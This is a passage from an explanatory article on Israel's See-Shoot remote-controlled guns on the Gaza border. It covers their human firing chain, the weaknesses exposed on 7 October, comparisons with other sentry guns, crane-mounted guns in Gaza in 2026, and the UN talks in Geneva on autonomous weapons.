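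Several officers told the oral historians that they opposed such moves. When the control room is next to the battalion's headquarters, the commander can walk in, look at the screen and question the soldier before he decides. The deputy commander of a battalion did this at Kissufim on 7 October before choosing where to send his men. If the room is far away, the commander has to rely on a communications link, which had just proved vulnerable to drones. But what happened at Nahal Oz is a strong argument for moving the rooms, and better doors and more guards would help only if the army could keep enough troops at every base on the fence.

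By October 2026 the army had moved some control rooms back, while others still had no protection against attack. It planned to fortify or relocate all of them, according to Arutz 7's *שלוש שנים אחרי האסון* (2026) ("Three years after the disaster"), which cited Israeli public radio. Observation soldiers were to learn to shoot and fight hand to hand, and the army had written new orders for them to follow during an attack. It also planned a more advanced version of See-Shoot, but the report gave no date and did not describe the changes.

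In November 2026 the Defence Ministry began to upgrade the barrier itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* lists stronger gates, engineering work against floods and erosion, and protected openings that let troops cross quickly. The ministry is also preparing for new intelligence sensors and adding defences against low-flying drones, especially those steered by fibre-optic cable. Cable-steered drones do not need a radio signal, so the jamming the army relied on in September 2023 would not stop them.

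The towers do not appear on that list. The army has not said how many still stand or how many it has repaired. It is not publicly known whether the new version will have a roof that can survive a drone attack.

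## Is it an autonomous weapon? The argument from 2007 to 2026

Reporters were calling the towers robots before the army had finished testing them. In June 2007 the technology site The Register ran the headline "Israel deploys robo-snipers on Gaza border", and Defense News wrote that the army was creating "automated kill zones" around Gaza. The Defense News article also explained that operators would push a button to fire, after someone had verified the target and authorised the shot. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) opened with automatic sensors that "would shoot anything" entering the border area, but two sentences later it said an operator could authorise the destruction of whatever the sensors found.

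### What officials said about automatic fire

The claim that Israel planned to remove the human operator rests largely on one phrase. Defense News quoted the army's goal as "a truly closed-loop sensor-to-shooter system", in which all the systems could work together on a single network. Noah Shachtman's *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (2009), a repost of his June 2007 Wired article, explained "closed-loop" as "no human intervention required". Years later, TRT World repeated that explanation as if it came from the Defense News reporter, Barbara Opall-Rome. TRT World also reported Rafael's position that a human operator makes the final decision.

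The rest of the quotation is about connecting systems, and the Israeli army uses "closed loop" in that sense too. The Jerusalem Post, describing an army strike cell, explained "closing the loop" as linking the sensor that detects a threat to the shooter that destroys it. It added that a sniper team could do this on its own, so the phrase doesn't imply that a machine fires without a person. Shachtman's reading was still reasonable, because engineers also use "closed loop" for machines that run without a person.

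Other statements from 2007 are harder to explain away. Opall-Rome wrote that a commanding officer would have to approve each shot until the army's leaders fully trusted the sensors and the young soldiers at the screens knew the system thoroughly. Under that plan, the army might eventually stop requiring the officer's approval, but a soldier would still push the button. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* cited an Israeli division commander who said the army would have to keep a man in the loop at least in the first phases of deployment. He seems to have thought that the guns might one day fire by themselves. A senior defence official quoted in Ynet's *Automated border* said that no border in the world had so many automatic devices and that this was "just the beginning", though the article also covered unmanned aircraft and boats.

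There is no good evidence that the army ever fielded an automatic mode. In 2010 it still required the battalion commander's approval, a step that Opall-Rome had described as temporary. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that the Israeli gun could only alert an operator, who then took control. But SIPRI's source was a Jane's Defence Weekly article from June 2007, which can't show how the towers worked ten years later. The accounts of 7 October are better evidence. In every account of a gun firing, a soldier fired it, even though the army never had more reason to let the guns fire on their own than it did that morning.

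### Five tasks in an attack

To shoot someone, a weapon and its crew have to detect a person, identify them, decide to shoot, aim and fire. A machine can take over some of these tasks without making the weapon autonomous. The table compares See-Shoot with two other guns. One is the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that Samsung completed in 2006. The other is a turret made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter. The Israeli army installed these turrets in the West Bank in 2022, the Associated Press reported that November. They track targets with AI and fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets.

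| Task | See-Shoot | SGR-A1 | Smart Shooter turrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors and observation soldiers | Cameras and software | Unclear from press reports |
| Identify | Observation soldier | Software recognises a human being; the operator judges who it is | Soldier |
| Decide | Battalion commander or deputy | Operator and commander | Soldier |
| Aim | Motors turn the gun; a soldier does the fine aiming | Software tracks the person; the operator can take over | Software follows the target |
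| Fire | Soldier | Operator, though some accounts describe an automatic mode | Soldier |

See-Shoot is automated mostly at the start of the process and in the first part of aiming. One control centre can run up to 15 guns, according to a Jane's article that Shachtman quotes.

The West Bank turrets fire less deadly ammunition but leave more of the aiming to software. Smart Shooter's rifle sights can also delay a shot until the computer calculates that it will hit. If the turrets work the same way, the soldier gives up control over the exact moment of firing but still chooses whom to shoot, the decision that most worries critics of autonomous weapons. More accurate aiming may also mean that fewer bystanders are hit.

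Whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself is disputed. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic mode, but a Samsung spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not automatically fire at people they detected. SIPRI accepted that the gun only alerts its operator, who can speak to the person through it and give a warning before deciding whether to fire. The software could reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender. SIPRI also wrote that the gun never stood in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, inferring this from the 1953 armistice, which bans weapons there. Yet a 2010 Stars and Stripes article that SIPRI cites is headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". The gun was out of service by 2017.

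SIPRI found only three models of robotic sentry gun in the world. It suggested that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" might be a more accurate name for them as armies then used them, since they were autonomous mainly in surveillance. *Losing Humanity* treated the Israeli and South Korean border guns as forerunners of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's term "robotic weapon" includes See-Shoot because it covers everything from remote-controlled drones to completely autonomous machines. Its narrower term, "fully autonomous weapon", excludes See-Shoot because it covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human input, or whose human supervisors have so little influence that the result is the same.

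*Where to Draw the Line* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, recommends the word "automated" for weapons like See-Shoot, in which machines assist an operator who keeps a meaningful role. In that sense "automated kill zone" was a fair description in 2007, but few newspaper readers would have understood it that way.

### How much the operator controls

See-Shoot is a good example for people who think remote weapons can stay under human control. A named commander approves the shot, a second person has to release a safety catch, and the soldier at the screen knows the land. The Super aEgis II, a newer South Korean gun, suggests that armies want this control for their own reasons. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode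 in which a person must enter a password to unlock the gun and give the command to shoot, and says all its customers use that mode.

But a person in the loop can still make a terrible decision. SIPRI cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew were under stress and expected an attack, so they mistook it for a diving fighter. Without the army's records of whom the towers shot and why, it is impossible to say whether human control has worked any better on the Gaza border.

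A more cautious view is that the soldier does make a decision, but much of it has been made before she sits down. The sensors have picked out a person, the gun may already point at him, and the army has set rules for how to interpret his presence there. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, then writing for the non-profit Article 36, cautioned in 2016 against relying on a person "simply pressing a 'fire' button", according to The Economist's *Israel’s use of AI in Gaza is coming under closer scrutiny*. The rules may matter more than the computer here. "Nobody has any business approaching our border fence," a senior Israeli official said in 2007, as Defense Industry Daily reported. If commanders took that literally, the operator would only have to judge where the man was standing.

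The best reply is that rules and expectations also shape what an infantryman does, and nobody says he has no control over his rifle. An operator with a zoom lens and months of experience watching the same fields may know more than the infantryman does. Soldiers also fired warning shots far more often than they shot to kill, which suggests that being in the restricted strip did not alone determine whether a person was killed. These points show that soldiers still made choices, but those choices depended heavily on their orders, and a soldier can follow a bad order carefully. This cautious view of human control fits the evidence from the strip best.

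Others worry more about what the gun could become than about how the army uses it. In *Robotic Guns* (2007), the American security writer Bruce Schneier called it "philosophically no different than land mines". One of his readers replied that a human still had to pull the trigger. That requirement may depend little on the hardware, since the Super aEgis II can wait for a person, fire under supervision or fire with nobody watching, according to its settings. A See-Shoot tower already has a camera, motors and an electrically fired gun. To make it autonomous, engineers would need software that connects an alert to the trigger, and a way around the second safety catch.

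Making such a gun shoot the right people would be much harder. SIPRI wrote in 2017 that sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a fighter. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, and current software could probably pick out a rifle. But in December 2009 the dispute was over whether men with a ladder and ropes had come to attack or to look for work, and better image recognition would not have settled that. A software change could therefore turn See-Shoot into an autonomous weapon fairly easily, but the army probably could not lawfully leave it switched on.

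According to SIPRI's summary of the debate, some lawyers argue that a gun which cannot recognise civilians or weigh proportionality must be unlawful in a fully autonomous mode. Others would allow it where an army can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and where the circumstances make force proportionate, citing the Korean zone as an example. Even under this second view, fully autonomous fire would have been unlawful in the Gaza strip before 2023, because farmers and scrap collectors worked there.

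### Whether 7 October is an argument for automatic fire

The Hamas attack exposed weaknesses that an autonomous gun would not share, because it would need neither permission nor an operator to fire. Permission to fire took up to two minutes, the officers who could give it were absent or fighting, and at Nahal Oz the operators came under attack.

Automatic fire would have helped only where a gun still worked and nobody could fire it in time, and no published account describes a tower in that state for long. Drones destroyed most of the guns at the start of the attack. Férey and Néron-Bancel write that the attackers also used drones and bulldozers to knock out sensors and communications, and a gun that chooses its own targets depends on its sensors even more than one operated by a soldier. At Yiftach, the soldiers were still at their screens after nearly all their guns were out of action. Automatic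 fire might have helped in the first minute or two, when some towers were probably intact and the firing procedure was too slow.

Human approval can be made faster. In 2020 Janes reported that the Israeli army had bought Fire Weaver, a Rafael network that uses software to assign targets to weapons. The soldier at the sensor and the soldier at the weapon must both agree to the shot, and a battalion command post must approve it. A Rafael representative said the process takes five seconds because nobody has to talk over a radio. A running man covers only about 20 metres in that time. The five seconds probably don't include the time a soldier needs to identify who she is looking at, but identification was easier than usual when the attack began. The army could also let operators fire on their own judgement once a mass attack is under way, which would have helped when the deputy commander at Nahal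 Oz was hit.

Ships already carry guns, such as the American Phalanx, that fire automatically at incoming missiles. According to SIPRI, Phalanx checks whether an object is approaching, whether it will hit and how fast it is moving. Those measurements are enough to recognise a missile, but they are little help in judging a man near a fence. Later that morning, captured Israelis were also among the people crossing the border. Haninah Levine, a critic of the system whom Shachtman quoted in 2007, expected Palestinians to send unarmed civilians towards the fence until soldiers learned to ignore the alarms, but an automatic gun would have shot those civilians.

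Some retired officers have nevertheless proposed something close to automatic fire. CISR's *Landmines Proposed as Solution for Israel’s Border Protection* (2023), citing the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that several former senior officers saw mines as one possible way to stop another invasion, including Danny Terza, a reserve colonel and expert in border fortifications. Mines would avoid the towers' failure because they have no cameras or communications links for drones to destroy. The proposal also brings back Schneier's comparison, because a mine kills whoever steps on it.

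The attack supports giving See-Shoot roofs, spare communications and safer control rooms much more strongly than it supports removing the operator. It also strengthens the case for quicker approval.

### The guns on cranes

In June 2026 a different kind of remote-controlled gun appeared inside Gaza. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights counted 23 military cranes with machine guns and cameras, all on the Israeli side of the Yellow Line, according to The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026). Tamer Nahed, a journalist in Gaza, described them as about 30 metres tall and said they fired "randomly and almost continuously" at tents and streets. He reported that three people were killed within two days, including a five-year-old girl. UNICEF said a crane-mounted gun had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent.

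It is not publicly known who makes the guns or whether they are connected to the new version of See-Shoot that the army is planning. Carroll's *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (2026) describes all the guns as remotely operated, while the Palestinian researchers said this only of some. Soldiers most likely fire them from a distance. Any machine gun is automatic in that it keeps firing while someone holds the trigger, so the headline of Mohanna and Bigot's *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (2026) need not mean that these guns are autonomous. If Nahed is right that the fire is random, that doesn't show that software chose the targets, because a soldier can also fire at random.

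The orders those soldiers work under are also in dispute. In July 2026 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) asked the defence minister and the army to cancel an open-fire policy that applies to civilians because they approach or cross the Yellow Line. ACRI's *Civilians Near or Crossing Gaza's Yellow Line Face Death* (2026) adds that this line and a second one, the Orange Line, close off at least 64.9 per cent of Gaza, and that their route changes and is not clearly marked. The restricted strip took up about 17 per cent in 2010. Such a policy leaves an operator less to decide than the 2010 "incrimination" procedure did, even if she fires every shot herself. But it would not explain the shooting of a girl in a tent unless the tent stood close to the line.

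### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for almost as long as See-Shoot has been in service. The Convention on Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2013 its 117 member states agreed to hold a first meeting of experts on the subject in May 2014, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records. Experts have met regularly since then. In November 2023 the member states told the experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, by consensus and without deciding whether it would be legally binding. In November 2026 governments in Geneva decided to start developing international rules. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures, and Russia has also resisted a binding treaty.

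Israel has opposed a new treaty throughout the talks. It argues that the existing laws of war are enough and that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. In December 2023 it abstained when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so Israel could have blocked the experts' 2023 mandate, but it did not. It conceded little by accepting the mandate, which left the legal status of any rules undecided.

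As the army has described it, See-Shoot would probably fall outside a ban on autonomous weapons, even as campaigners for a treaty define them. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* distinguishes weapons that detect targets and apply force in response to sensors from those where a human operator sets the specific place and moment of the attack, as a soldier does with See-Shoot.

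The wording could still matter a good deal. The experts' earlier drafts described a weapon that can select and engage a target without human intervention. The word "can" means this description would cover a gun like the Super aEgis II even when its owner keeps it in the mode that needs a password, as well as the next See-Shoot if Rafael gave it an automatic mode for emergencies. Rules on the quality of human control would reach further, since they could require that an operator have enough time and information to refuse a shot.

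Either kind of rule would be hard to check. An inspector at the foot of a tower cannot see whether a soldier or a program fires the gun, so treaty inspectors would need records of who approved each shot. The army would probably call those records secret, as it did when Haaretz asked how many people the operators had shot.
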